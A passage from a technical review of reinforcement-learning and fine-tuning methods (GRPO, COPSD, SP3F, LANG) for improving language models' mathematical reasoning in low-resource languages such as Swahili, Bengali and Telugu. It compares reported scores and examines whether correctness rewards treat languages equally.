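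Models reason less accurately in low-resource languages partly because they get little training in reasoning in them. In the post-training experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on only 1,000 reasoning examples translated from English into Telugu. Its AIME accuracy when reasoning in Telugu was 15.3%, compared with 3.3% after training on the 20,000 English examples. The model trained on English examples still did better, scoring 34.0%, when it reasoned in English about the Telugu questions.

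The team also tried examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written directly in each language. The translated examples generally worked better, by an average of 24 points in Chinese, 9 in French and only 1 to 4 in most other languages, though DeepSeek-R1's examples did better in Marathi. For French and Japanese, the larger English set worked slightly better than either kind, so examples in the target language helped most in the languages where the model was weakest.

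Finally, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the mistakes a 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model made on AIME, and native speakers checked its classifications. Failures to produce a proper response, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% of errors with English reasoning to 11.3% with reasoning in the question's language. Faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6% to 34.4% of errors, but the model made more errors overall when reasoning in the question's language, so the smaller share doesn't mean it reasoned better. Misunderstood questions made up a similar share in both cases.

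All of this training was SFT. The results show that models need practice to reason at length in a language, but they don't show how much of that practice reinforcement learning in English could replace.

### Reasoning without stored knowledge

A model might also fail a question because it learned a required fact only in another language. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, tested whether reasoning transfers better when no such fact is needed. They generated multiple-choice questions in ten languages. Each question contained all the information needed to answer it, and the tasks included adding 11 and 645 and deleting the second word from a list. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters each on the English questions and tested them in the other nine languages.

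Their transfer ratio starts with the questions a model answers correctly in English and takes the share it also answers correctly in the other language, then corrects for guessing:

transfer ratio = (share also correct − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. If a model answers 80 questions correctly in English and 74 of those correctly in Chinese, the share is 0.925 and the ratio is 0.90.

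In seven of the nine languages, the ratio was often above 90%. On questions that also required general knowledge, transfer was clearly better when the team supplied relevant facts, and it improved as they supplied more. Word problems may also require some knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, but they state most of what the solver needs.

The exceptions depended on the model. LLaMA-2 and Mistral transferred poorly to Arabic and Hebrew, and BLOOMZ to German and Hebrew. When Hu and colleagues used versions of LLaMA-2 or Mistral that other developers had trained further in Arabic or Hebrew, transfer rose sharply, to over 95% in Hebrew. So weakness in the language seems to have limited transfer, even though the reasoning was simple.

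The models could respond only with an option such as A or B and wrote no chain of thought, so bad reasoning in Arabic or Hebrew prose can't explain the low ratios. The questions came from templates with repeated wording, so a ratio above 90% on them doesn't mean that a model can read varied word problems equally well. Swahili wasn't among the languages.

### When a group has nothing to teach

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong. If a model solves each question with probability p, the chance that a group of n rollouts contains both right and wrong answers is

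chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the accuracies of Huang and colleagues' smallest model before training, assuming that every question is equally hard. The group sizes are those used in *DeepSeek-R1*, *DeepSeekMath* and the experiments by Dobler and colleagues.

| Question language | Accuracy before training (%) | Mixed groups of 8 (%) | Mixed groups of 16 (%) | Mixed groups of 64 (%) |
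|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 97 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 45 | 70 | 99 |
| Bengali | 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 54 |

With groups of eight rollouts, the model would learn from nearly every English problem at the start of training, but from fewer than one in ten Bengali problems. Larger groups help, though 64 rollouts take eight times as much compute as eight. The real figures would be lower, because questions vary in difficulty. If the model always solved the same 7.3% of Swahili questions and never solved any others, no group would contain both right and wrong answers.

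The shortage of mixed groups should ease as training raises accuracy. At 10% accuracy, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones, and at 25% accuracy, 90% would. Easier problems can also prevent the shortage. When Dobler and colleagues adjusted the difficulty to each model, training in Swahili raised Swahili scores on the practised tasks more than training in English raised English scores.

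A shortage of correct rollouts can limit gains this way only when the training problems are in the low-resource language. A model trained on English problems learns from English groups, almost all of which contain both correct and incorrect rollouts, so the shortage can't explain why its Swahili score barely improves.

### Why Bengali gained and Swahili did not

When Huang and colleagues trained a model in English, its Bengali scores rose by 46.3 points and its Swahili scores by only 2.2. Both gains came from the same training groups, and Bengali started lower, so neither the amount of feedback nor the starting accuracy explains the difference.

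A simple calculation helps test whether misreading explains the smaller gains. Suppose a model's score is the share of questions it understands multiplied by the share of those it can solve. English training should improve its ability to solve problems but not its understanding of Swahili or Bengali. Scores in those languages should then rise in the same proportion as the English score, which went from 63.4% to 85.8%. The table compares this prediction with the results for all three of Huang and colleagues' base models.

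| Base model and question language | Before (%) | Predicted (%) | After (%) | After, as a share of the English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Swahili | 7.3 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Bengali | 1.2 | 1.6 | 47.5 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 4.5 | 5.4 | 19.2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 39.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 75% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Swahili | 4.0 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Bengali | 5.7 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 25% |

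The prediction is almost exact for Swahili in the smallest Qwen model. The improvement in problem-solving may have transferred almost fully, but only to the few questions the model interpreted correctly, which could explain why Swahili's MTI was as high as 0.85 despite its small gain.

The prediction fails completely for Bengali in the same model. Training on English problems can't have taught the model Bengali, so it must already have been able to read many of the questions it got wrong. It probably wasn't giving answers that the verifier accepted. SFT on English solutions also raised its Bengali score substantially while slightly lowering its Swahili score, as expected if the model mainly had trouble giving acceptable answers in Bengali and reading the questions in Swahili. The other four scores also beat the prediction, so those models probably learned to answer more reliably too.

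Bengali does not gain this much in every model. In SmolLM3, Bengali and Swahili both remained far behind English, with Bengali only 5.7 points ahead of Swahili.

Bad reasoning in Swahili, rather than misreading of the questions, could have produced the same pattern, since Huang and colleagues don't report which language their English-trained model used to answer Swahili and Bengali questions. Kang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B suggest that misreading is the more likely explanation. Qwen3-4B scored 53.9 points higher in Bengali than in Swahili, and supplying the English meaning of the questions reduced the difference to 6.4 points. But Qwen3-4B is newer than Huang and colleagues' models and had much more post-training, so supplying the English meaning to their models before and after GRPO would be a more direct test.

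## Which training methods raise low-resource languages most?

No method is clearly best, because each team tested its own on different models with different scoring. The largest gain against a good control came from adding a judge that compares the model's attempts with an English solution, which raised Telugu accuracy on MGSM from 14.3% to 34.1%. Another method trains a model to imitate the answers it gives when it can see the English version. It beat GRPO in most of the 17 African languages tested, but GRPO had almost no training signal in that test. Giving hints early in training and then withdrawing them brought smaller gains.

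### A model that learns from its own English

*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* calls its method COPSD. It uses two copies of one model. The student sees only a problem in, say, Zulu. The teacher also sees the problem in English and a worked English solution. A training step has three parts:

1. The student writes a solution in Zulu.
2. At every token of that solution, both copies give probabilities for the next token.
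3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

The quantity to reduce is the average over all tokens of

distance = Σ_v p_S(v) × log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. Suppose the student has misread a phrase and gives a probability of 0.8 to doubling a number and 0.2 to halving it. The teacher, which has read the English, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is then 1.36, and it would be zero if they agreed. A wrong solution can therefore teach the student something at every token, while GRPO learns nothing from eight wrong rollouts.

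The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with a separate copy for each of 17 African languages, on 500 mathematics problems that Gemini 3 Flash had translated. In both training and testing, each chain of thought began with a sentence in the target language, which steered the model to reason in that language. The table shows the percentage of AfriMGSM problems that each model solved at least once in twelve attempts.

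| Model and training | Average of 17 | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba | Twi | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 9.1 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 9.2 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, COPSD | 15.5 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 19.2 | 47.6 | 29.2 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 19.4 | 46.0 | 29.6 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
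| Qwen3-4B, COPSD | 20.6 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 19.4 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 19.2 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, COPSD | 23.6 | 66.8 | 46.8 | 19.6 | 15.2 | 27.6 |

COPSD beat GRPO in all 17 languages with the smallest model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its average lead was only 1.3 points, and GRPO did better in six languages. Even the best average is low for school problems, given that the models had twelve attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve a problem at least once in twelve attempts 46% of the time.

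GRPO was a weak baseline here. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of these school problems even once in twelve attempts, so most groups of eight rollouts on the training problems were probably all wrong. The team took most of the GRPO settings from an earlier paper on self-distillation, and didn't try easier problems or a round of SFT before GRPO. Dobler and colleagues, who adjusted the difficulty to each model, got large gains from GRPO in Swahili on the tasks used in training. COPSD also had more information than GRPO, because its teacher saw worked solutions while GRPO used only final answers. SFT on translated solutions would have been a useful third comparison.

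The result is also harder to interpret because the team kept, for each language and method, the model version that scored highest on AfriMGSM itself with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At that limit, GRPO averaged about two points above the untrained model at every size, and COPSD's lead over GRPO in the largest model was only 1.2 points. GRPO's advantage over the untrained model disappeared at 4,096 tokens, so GRPO may mostly have taught the models to finish sooner. Some of COPSD's gain also reflects answer formatting, since its accuracy during training tended to rise and fall with the share of responses that put an answer in the required box.

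On PolyMath's medium level, COPSD raised Qwen3-4B's score by 32.0 points in Swahili, 32.8 in Telugu and 15.2 in Bengali. A problem counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. Gains in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Russian were smaller. The comparison was only with the untrained model.

COPSD may harm models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) found that self-distillation made five Qwen3 and OLMo models worse on long chains of thought. COPSD trained on solutions of at most 2,048 tokens, and the two larger models reached their best scores within a few updates and then declined.

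### A judge that has read the English solution

Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, keep GRPO but add a reward that can tell one wrong attempt from another. They call the method SP3F. It starts with SFT on English solutions that GPT-5 Nano translated into 17 other languages, along with the English originals. This is meant to make correct rollouts less rare. A variant of GRPO then samples eight rollouts per problem, and GPT-4o mini compares every pair of them, choosing the one closer to the English solution. The reward has four parts, each worth at most one point:

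reward = correct answer + correct format + right language + share of comparisons won

A rollout that wins six of its seven comparisons gets 0.86 from the last part of the reward, even if its answer is wrong. Eight wrong rollouts can therefore have different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems in 18 languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba. It tested the model on MGSM and on the 100 translated MATH500 problems from MCLM. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight attempts.

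| Model | MGSM, Swahili | MGSM, Telugu | MGSM, Bengali | MGSM, English | MATH, Swahili | MATH, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 40.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After SFT | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| SFT, then RLVR without the judge | 12.2 | 14.3 | 53.5 | 91.0 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| SFT, then RLVR with the judge | 20.5 | 34.1 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 27.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.8 | 13.9 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 7.7 | 25.1 |
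| Instruct, translating the question first | 18.0 | 29.7 | 42.9 | – | 32.5 | 51.5 |

The rows with and without the judge are the best-controlled comparison among these methods. On school problems, the judge added 8.3 points in Swahili and 19.8 in Telugu, but only 2.1 in English. This pattern is consistent with the judge helping most where correct rollouts are rare.

After SFT, accuracy on school problems stayed below 1% in Swahili and Telugu, so correct rollouts in those languages were still scarce. RLVR without the judge then raised both scores above 12%. Much of that improvement probably came from the other languages in the mixture, which supplied correct rollouts from the start.

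The judge is not very good at recognizing sound reasoning, the task that matters most here. The team tested it on pairs of responses with wrong final answers, where one response in each pair took its reasoning from a correct solution. The judge picked that response 59.9% of the time when it had the English solution and 46.5% of the time when it did not, which is slightly worse than guessing. A weak preference can still help over many thousands of comparisons.

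Training worked almost as well when the judge was not given the English solution. The trained model averaged 74.2% on MGSM, compared with 75.3% when the judge had the solution, and 53.6% on the MATH problems, compared with 56.8%. Most of the judge's benefit therefore seems to come from having an outside model compare attempts, even without the solution. This is only a rough estimate because the paper gives two different MGSM averages for the full method, 72.5% and 75.3%.

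Some of the gain on harder problems may also come from using less of the target language. On the MATH problems, the share of responses that were at least 70% Telugu fell from 97.2% without the judge to 68.2% with it, and the Swahili share fell from 96.0% to 77.4%. On school problems, both shares stayed above 99%, so a switch of language can't explain the gains there.

Sutawika and colleagues stress that their model beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an eighth of the training examples. This comparison is less useful because developers train instruct models for many purposes besides mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also solved strangely few of the easy Swahili problems, 0.8%, compared with 7.7% of the harder ones. It may often have failed to put a Swahili answer in the box.

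### Hints that shrink during training

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, make correct rollouts more common by showing the model part of a solution. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for difficult problems, and GPT-4o mini translated it. After a short round of SFT, GRPO training begins with the whole solution in the prompt and gradually removes it from the end:

share of the solution shown = ½ × (1 + cos(π × t / T))

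Here t is the current training step and T is the step when the hints are due to end. If T is 400 and a solution has 1,000 tokens, the model sees all 1,000 at the start, 853 at step 100, 500 at step 200 and 146 at step 300.

Hints can also end early. The software tracks the share of groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts, and stops giving hints once a running average of that share passes a threshold. It does this separately for high-, medium- and low-resource languages, so languages with fewer successes can keep their hints for longer. Swahili is on the same schedule as Arabic, Bengali and Thai.

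Withdrawing the hints is essential, because a model that always trains with them can earn high rewards without learning to solve problems alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 10.1% on MMATH when the hints stayed in place throughout training, compared with 28.6% for the full method. MMATH has 374 problems in ten languages, mostly from MATH500, and these scores count an answer only if it is correct and the whole response is in the question's language.

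LANG gives a rollout one point if its answer, format and language are all correct, and zero otherwise. On MMATH, this kept reasoning in the question's language with little or no loss of accuracy. When responses in any language counted, LANG solved 29.4% of the problems, compared with 28.9% for GRPO without a language reward. But almost all of the GRPO model's correct answers to non-English questions had switched to another language, and its score fell to 3.3% when only responses in the question's language counted.

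MMATH leaves out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The results are much less impressive on PolyMath, which includes them. The table shows weighted scores for the same 7-billion-parameter model. "Matched" scores require the response to be in the question's language. Telugu was not in the training data.

| Training | Swahili, any language | Swahili, matched | Bengali, any language | Bengali, matched | Telugu, any language | Telugu, matched |
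|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| GRPO | 6.5 | 2.1 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| GRPO with language reward | 7.7 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| mGRPO | 9.8 | 2.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| LANG | 4.1 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

LANG has the best matched scores, which count only correct answers in the required language, in Swahili and Telugu. Its Swahili lead over GRPO with a language reward is 0.9 points, which two questions could account for, since each question at PolyMath's top level is worth 0.43 points. When correct answers in any language count, LANG scored lower than the untrained model in Swahili and Bengali. In Telugu, LANG's matched score is higher than its overall score, which is impossible because every matched answer is also a correct answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's Thai results on MMATH have the same problem with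 a larger gap, at 19.5% matched and 14.8% overall, so at least one score in each pair must be wrong.

The paper's headline gains, 24.1% on MMATH and 18.7% on PolyMath, are averages of relative gains across four models. They match the published scores only if the baseline is GRPO plus a language reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accounts for most of both averages. Its relative gain on MMATH was 77%, because the baseline fell from 10.5% before training to 6.5%, while LANG reached 11.5%. In the three Qwen models, the relative gains were between 5% and 9%, or at most 2.3 points. The baseline used the same training settings as LANG, which is fair in one sense, but those settings evidently didn't suit the baseline when training Llama. The team also compared hint thresholds on the same two benchmarks it used for its results. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.4, LANG did worse than the baseline in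 high-resource languages.

### Other ways to use English

*Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model* (Faisal, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response for resembling an English one by a much larger Qwen3 model. One score measures how close the final answers are in meaning, and two others compare the reasoning, once directly and once after translation into English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 68.9% to 77.1% on MGSM, compared with 70.6% after SFT and 71.3% after reinforcement learning with a general-purpose reward model. For Qwen3-32B, the method beat the general-purpose reward model by only 0.7 points. The paper doesn't include a baseline that rewards correct answers, the obvious choice for mathematics. Similarity in meaning may also be a poor check on numbers, since a wrong number can appear in an otherwise identical sentence.

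*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution both as a whole and step by step. It adds a point for reasoning in the question's language. This resembles the reward Zhang and colleagues used.

*TAPO* (2026) most directly addresses misreading of the question, which Kang and colleagues found accounts for much of the gap. It trains a model to translate the question into English before solving it and rewards the translation and the reasoning separately, so a good translation can still receive some reward when the model then makes an arithmetic mistake. The model reasons and answers in English, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

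*IRIS*, the study of Hindi and Marathi, alternates between SFT on increasingly hard problems and reinforcement learning in which the model continues from a partial solution. As in LANG, starting partway through makes success more likely. The solutions are machine-translated from English.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) relies less on English. In its method, polyGRPO, one rollout in each group can reason in any language, and the software assigns random languages to the others. Rollouts in a stronger language can then supply correct answers when the rest fail. The mGRPO baseline in LANG's experiments appears to be the same method, and it had the highest Swahili and Telugu scores in the table when the language of the response didn't matter. But mGRPO trained on a different set of 1,703 problems, with five rollouts per problem instead of eight, so its scores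 don't show that random reasoning languages are better than hints.

### Gains in languages outside the training data

LANG provides the best-controlled evidence that such gains can extend to new languages. On PolyMath, LANG raised the 7-billion-parameter model's matched score by 1.8 points more than the baseline did in seven untrained languages, and by 1.6 points more in the ten trained ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's Telugu score rose from 10.8 to 14.9 with LANG and to 13.4 with the baseline, so most of that gain did not depend on the hints.

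Sutawika and colleagues tested their model on the MATH problems in eight untrained languages, including Gujarati, Punjabi and Tagalog. It beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in all of them, by an average of 3.4 points. They did not report scores in these languages before training or without the judge, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from transfer.

The COPSD experiments don't test transfer between languages, because each copy of the model was trained on one language and tested in the same language. Faisal and colleagues trained on eight fairly well-resourced languages. Their MGSM average also includes untrained languages such as Swahili and Telugu, but it doesn't show how the model did in either. *TAPO* also reports gains in untrained languages, though only in smaller models.

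### Which scores can be compared

Scores from different papers can't be used to rank these methods because the papers measure performance differently. In Swahili, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 66.8 after COPSD, 20.5 after SP3F and 3.4 after LANG. The COPSD score allows twelve attempts at each school problem, while the SP3F score is the average accuracy of single attempts. The LANG score is PolyMath's weighted score on mostly harder problems, and it gives no credit for correct answers in the wrong language.

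The same model can have very different scores on the same test before training. In the SP3F experiments, untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.6% of MGSM's English problems and 2.6% of the Bengali ones, while Huang and colleagues reported 75.9% and 39.7%. Differences in prompts and answer formats are the most likely reason, and they make gains over an untrained base model especially hard to compare.

A method can also do worse when another team runs it. Zhang and colleagues reported clear improvements from theirs, but when Fan and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average matched score on PolyMath fell from 12.7 to 12.0. The two teams started from different models, and Dobler and colleagues warn that results from a single model can mislead.

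The most useful comparisons are therefore those within a paper that change one thing, such as training with and without the judge. Translation should also be one of the baselines. In the SP3F experiments, when the instruct model first translated the questions itself, it outscored the specially trained model on the MATH problems in Swahili and Telugu. Translations from a stronger model also greatly raised Swahili scores in Kang and colleagues' experiments. For someone who only needs the answer, translation may work better than any of the training methods here.

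### What the methods have in common

Most of these methods give the model something to learn from before it can reliably solve a problem in the target language. Hints and partial solutions raise the chance of a correct rollout. COPSD and the judge extract a training signal from differences within wrong attempts, and polyGRPO uses successful attempts in other languages. The added information usually comes from English, as a solution, a translation or a model that reasons well in English.

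They also depend on machine translation to produce training problems, which limits where they can work. LANG seems to rely heavily on translation quality, although Fan and colleagues say it doesn't. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with a smaller open translation model, LANG's average fell from 15.6 to 13.8 on PolyMath and from 28.6% to 25.1% on MMATH. That put it below GRPO with a language reward, which had scored 13.9 and 26.3% with the better translations.

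## Is a reward for correct answers neutral across languages?

A reward for correct answers is neutral in the sense that a faithfully translated problem has the same answer in every language, but that doesn't make training neutral. A verifier may misparse the way a language writes numbers, and a model may rarely receive the reward in its weaker languages. Training may also widen the gap between languages or move the reasoning into English. The word problems are mostly about American life, although changing the setting usually affects scores much less than changing the language.

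### What developers claim

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named RLVR, describes replacing a reward model, which older methods train on people's preferences, with a deterministic function that checks the answer. The same response therefore always gets the same reward, which is a narrower claim than neutrality between languages. Preferences still shaped the model, because the team trained it on them before RLVR. RLVR also worked best when the network that estimates how well an attempt will score started out as a reward model. In a later book, Lambert notes that reasoning models trained with RLVR "still utilize large amounts of RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

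In *DeepSeek-R1*, the DeepSeek team describes a model exploring ways of reasoning "independent of human priors". This is true in that nobody wrote solutions for the model to imitate. But its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English, which the team suggests may be why it mixed the two languages in its reasoning. The team uses the phrase "objective feedback on correctness" about computer programs, which they could run on test cases. For mathematics, they say that fixed rules can reliably check an answer given in a specified format.

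In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward functions "objective (non-gameable)" and said this is why developers can train against them for so long. Such a reward can still be easier to earn in English than in Swahili.

Two teams come closer to a claim about language. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Culture Gap*, call the scoring of final answers "language-agnostic and comparable", because it doesn't depend on how a model words its reasoning. Park and colleagues, in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, also call a reward for accuracy alone language-agnostic, but they name it as a cause of the drift into English. The neutrality that Zhou and colleagues dispute therefore seems to be more an assumption than a published claim. It could mean any of these things:

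- The right answer is the same in every language.
- The verifier recognises a right answer however a language writes it.
- A model has the same chance of earning the reward in every language.
- Training improves every language equally.
- The reward doesn't favour reasoning in any one language.

### One answer, several notations

The right answer stays the same only if the translation is faithful. In one MGSM question, an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon in English but 5 times less in German. A model that read the German correctly would get an answer that didn't match the answer key. In training, a reward based on that key would penalise careful reading and reward any attempt that reached the English answer.

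Other questions have two defensible answers even in English. In one, Gene sews a quilt with one block for each vacation he has taken. He has taken four a year since he was 23, and he is now 34, so he has 44 blocks, or 48 if both the first and last years count. Better wording would fix such questions, so they don't show that arithmetic differs between languages.

Notation is harder to deal with because a verifier can reject a correct answer. Suppose the answer to a French question is 2000, and a model makes eight attempts, four reasoning in French and four in English. Three attempts in each language are correct, but the French ones end in "2.000" and the English ones in "2,000". The extraction program that Peter and colleagues found faulty would read the English answers as 2000 and the French ones as 2. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate with an accurate verifier and with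 one that uses this program.

| Attempts | Number | Accurate verifier | Verifier that reads "2.000" as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French reasoning, right | 3 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| French reasoning, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −0.77 |
| English reasoning, right | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| English reasoning, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | −0.77 |

With the faulty verifier, GRPO makes three correct French solutions less likely, as if they were wrong. It also favors English, even though the model is equally accurate in both languages. The advantages add up to −3.10 for French and +3.10 for English, whereas with an accurate verifier they add up to zero in each language.

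The model could avoid the penalty by reasoning in English or by writing 2000 without a separator. Either change would raise its measured French accuracy without improving its mathematics. If all eight attempts ended in "2.000", every reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The verifier could also give full credit to a wrong answer, such as "2.000" written to mean two thousand when the right answer is 2.

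This example is hypothetical because Peter and colleagues studied testing, not training, but their results show which languages such a verifier would affect. On the original French questions, changing only the extraction program raised GPT-5's score by 10.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8.8, but left both DeepSeek models' scores unchanged. Across all eleven models, it raised English scores by at most 0.8 points and Swahili scores by at most 1.2. A better verifier would therefore help French and Bengali speakers most and do almost nothing for Swahili speakers.

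A better verifier has to account for the number convention in use, since "2.000" is a valid way to write 2 in English. Putting the answer in a box helps the program find it but doesn't show whether the full stop is a decimal point or a thousands separator. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by telling the model to write whole numbers without separators, as long as the model follows that instruction equally well in every language.

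### Unequal chances of a reward

Even with a perfect verifier, a model earns more rewards in the languages it knows best. Before training, the Qwen2.5-3B-Base model used by Huang and colleagues solved 63.4% of MGSM's problems in English and 1.2% in Bengali. Given the same problems in both languages, it would earn the reward about fifty times as often in English.

Developers can even out the model's chances of success across languages by matching the difficulty of the problems to its ability in each one, as Dobler and colleagues did, but the model then trains on easier mathematics in its weaker languages.

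*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* found that GRPO hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on school problems, and suggests sparse rewards as the likely reason. For one Russian question, the trained model's response was identical to the original model's. Too little training could also explain these results, so they are only weak evidence that sparse rewards were the cause.

Rules unrelated to correctness can make the chances of reward more unequal across languages. *Tülu 3* deducted 10 points from a response that reached the token limit before finishing, the same number it awarded for a right answer. Its mathematics problems were in English. The same rule would probably penalize Swahili responses more often, because Swahili text usually takes more tokens.

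### The same reward can widen or narrow a gap

Huang and colleagues' results also show that equal rewards don't produce equal gains across languages. The table, calculated from their scores, gives the gap in percentage points between a model's MGSM accuracy in English and in each of six other languages. A negative figure means the model scored higher in the other language than in English.

| Question language | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Qwen2.5-3B, English training | SmolLM3-3B, untrained | SmolLM3-3B, English training | SmolLM3-3B, German training |
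|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.7 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| French | 24.5 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 43.9 | 24.6 | 11.2 | 25.1 | 16.0 |
| Thai | 45.8 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.0 | 7.9 |
| Swahili | 56.1 | 76.3 | 25.3 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| Bengali | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 65.1 | 53.8 |

Training the Qwen model in English narrowed the gap between English and seven of the nine other languages tested. The gap for Bengali fell from 62.2 to 38.3 points, but the gap for Swahili grew from 56.1 to 76.3. In SmolLM3, the same training widened all nine gaps. Training SmolLM3 on German translations of the problems narrowed six of them, but the gaps for Swahili and Bengali still more than doubled. Every run rewarded correct answers, so the differences must come from the model and the training language.

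All nine languages gained in all three runs, so a wider gap doesn't mean that any language got worse. Some of the widening in SmolLM3 was unavoidable, because the model solved only 29.3% of the English problems before training, and no gap could have been larger than 29.3 points at that stage. With English training, its Swahili score rose from 14% to 19% of its English score, even as the gap in points nearly tripled. But it still solved only 16.5% of the Swahili problems, which is what matters to someone asking questions in Swahili.

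### How the reward favours English reasoning

A reward for correct answers favours English wherever English reasoning succeeds more often, even though the verifier gives it no extra credit. Xu and colleagues tested for this difference by asking DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason either in English or in the language of the question. Both models did worse when they reasoned in Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo or Amharic, and the drops were statistically significant.

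In Twi, which had the lowest scores of all, the drop was not significant in either model. The team's explanation is that the questions were hard for the models whichever language they reasoned in. Since the push towards English depends on how much better the models do when they reason in English, a reward for correct answers might push them towards English on Swahili questions but be nearly neutral on Twi ones, where they fail most often.

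A switch to English can also make a model's performance look more equal across languages. Park and colleagues compared the problems that one model solved in English and in Chinese before and after training, during which its reasoning drifted into English. After training, there were more problems that it solved in both languages and fewer that it solved only in English. They think this happened because the model was using its stronger English reasoning on Chinese questions, not because its Chinese reasoning had improved. Training narrowed the gap in correct answers between the two languages, but it left anyone who wanted to read the working in Chinese worse off.

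### Word problems set in America

Translating a word problem usually leaves its setting unchanged. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of GSM8K's problems have American names, dollars and settings such as buying baseball tickets. *Tülu 3* used GSM8K for training, and Huang's and Park's teams trained on translations of it. A model trained on translations of these problems is therefore still trained on text about American life.

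Tomar and colleagues tested whether the setting matters by rewriting GSM8K's 1,319 test problems in English for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa, keeping the numbers the same. Llama 3.1 8B's average score over five kinds of prompt was 13 points lower on the African version than on the American one, and 8.7 points lower on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B's scores barely changed, and were slightly higher on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions.

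In one of the problems, Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week. The solver must find his total hours over four weeks. Mixtral, another open model, correctly answered 36 hours. When the name was changed to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, Mixtral left out "three times a week" and answered 12 hours.

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in *Lost in Cultural Translation*. They adapted 1,198 of the same problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, and tested 14 models. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered correctly in all three attempts. The drops ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and some were not statistically significant. Some mistakes were clearly linked to the new setting. For example, some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde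 but handled 0.1 dollars correctly.

Some of the adapted problems are strange, however. A question about boxes of chocolate bars became one about boxes of Sai bhaji, a spinach and lentil dish that isn't counted by the piece. In others, "wife" became "jija", which means a sister's husband. A model that does worse on these questions may be reacting to the odd wording rather than to an unfamiliar culture. Tomar and colleagues' five versions may have similar faults, since the three people who checked them were of Indian origin.

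Both teams also started from a public test that models may have seen in training, so any rewording might lower scores. Neither made a version with different American names, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewording alone.

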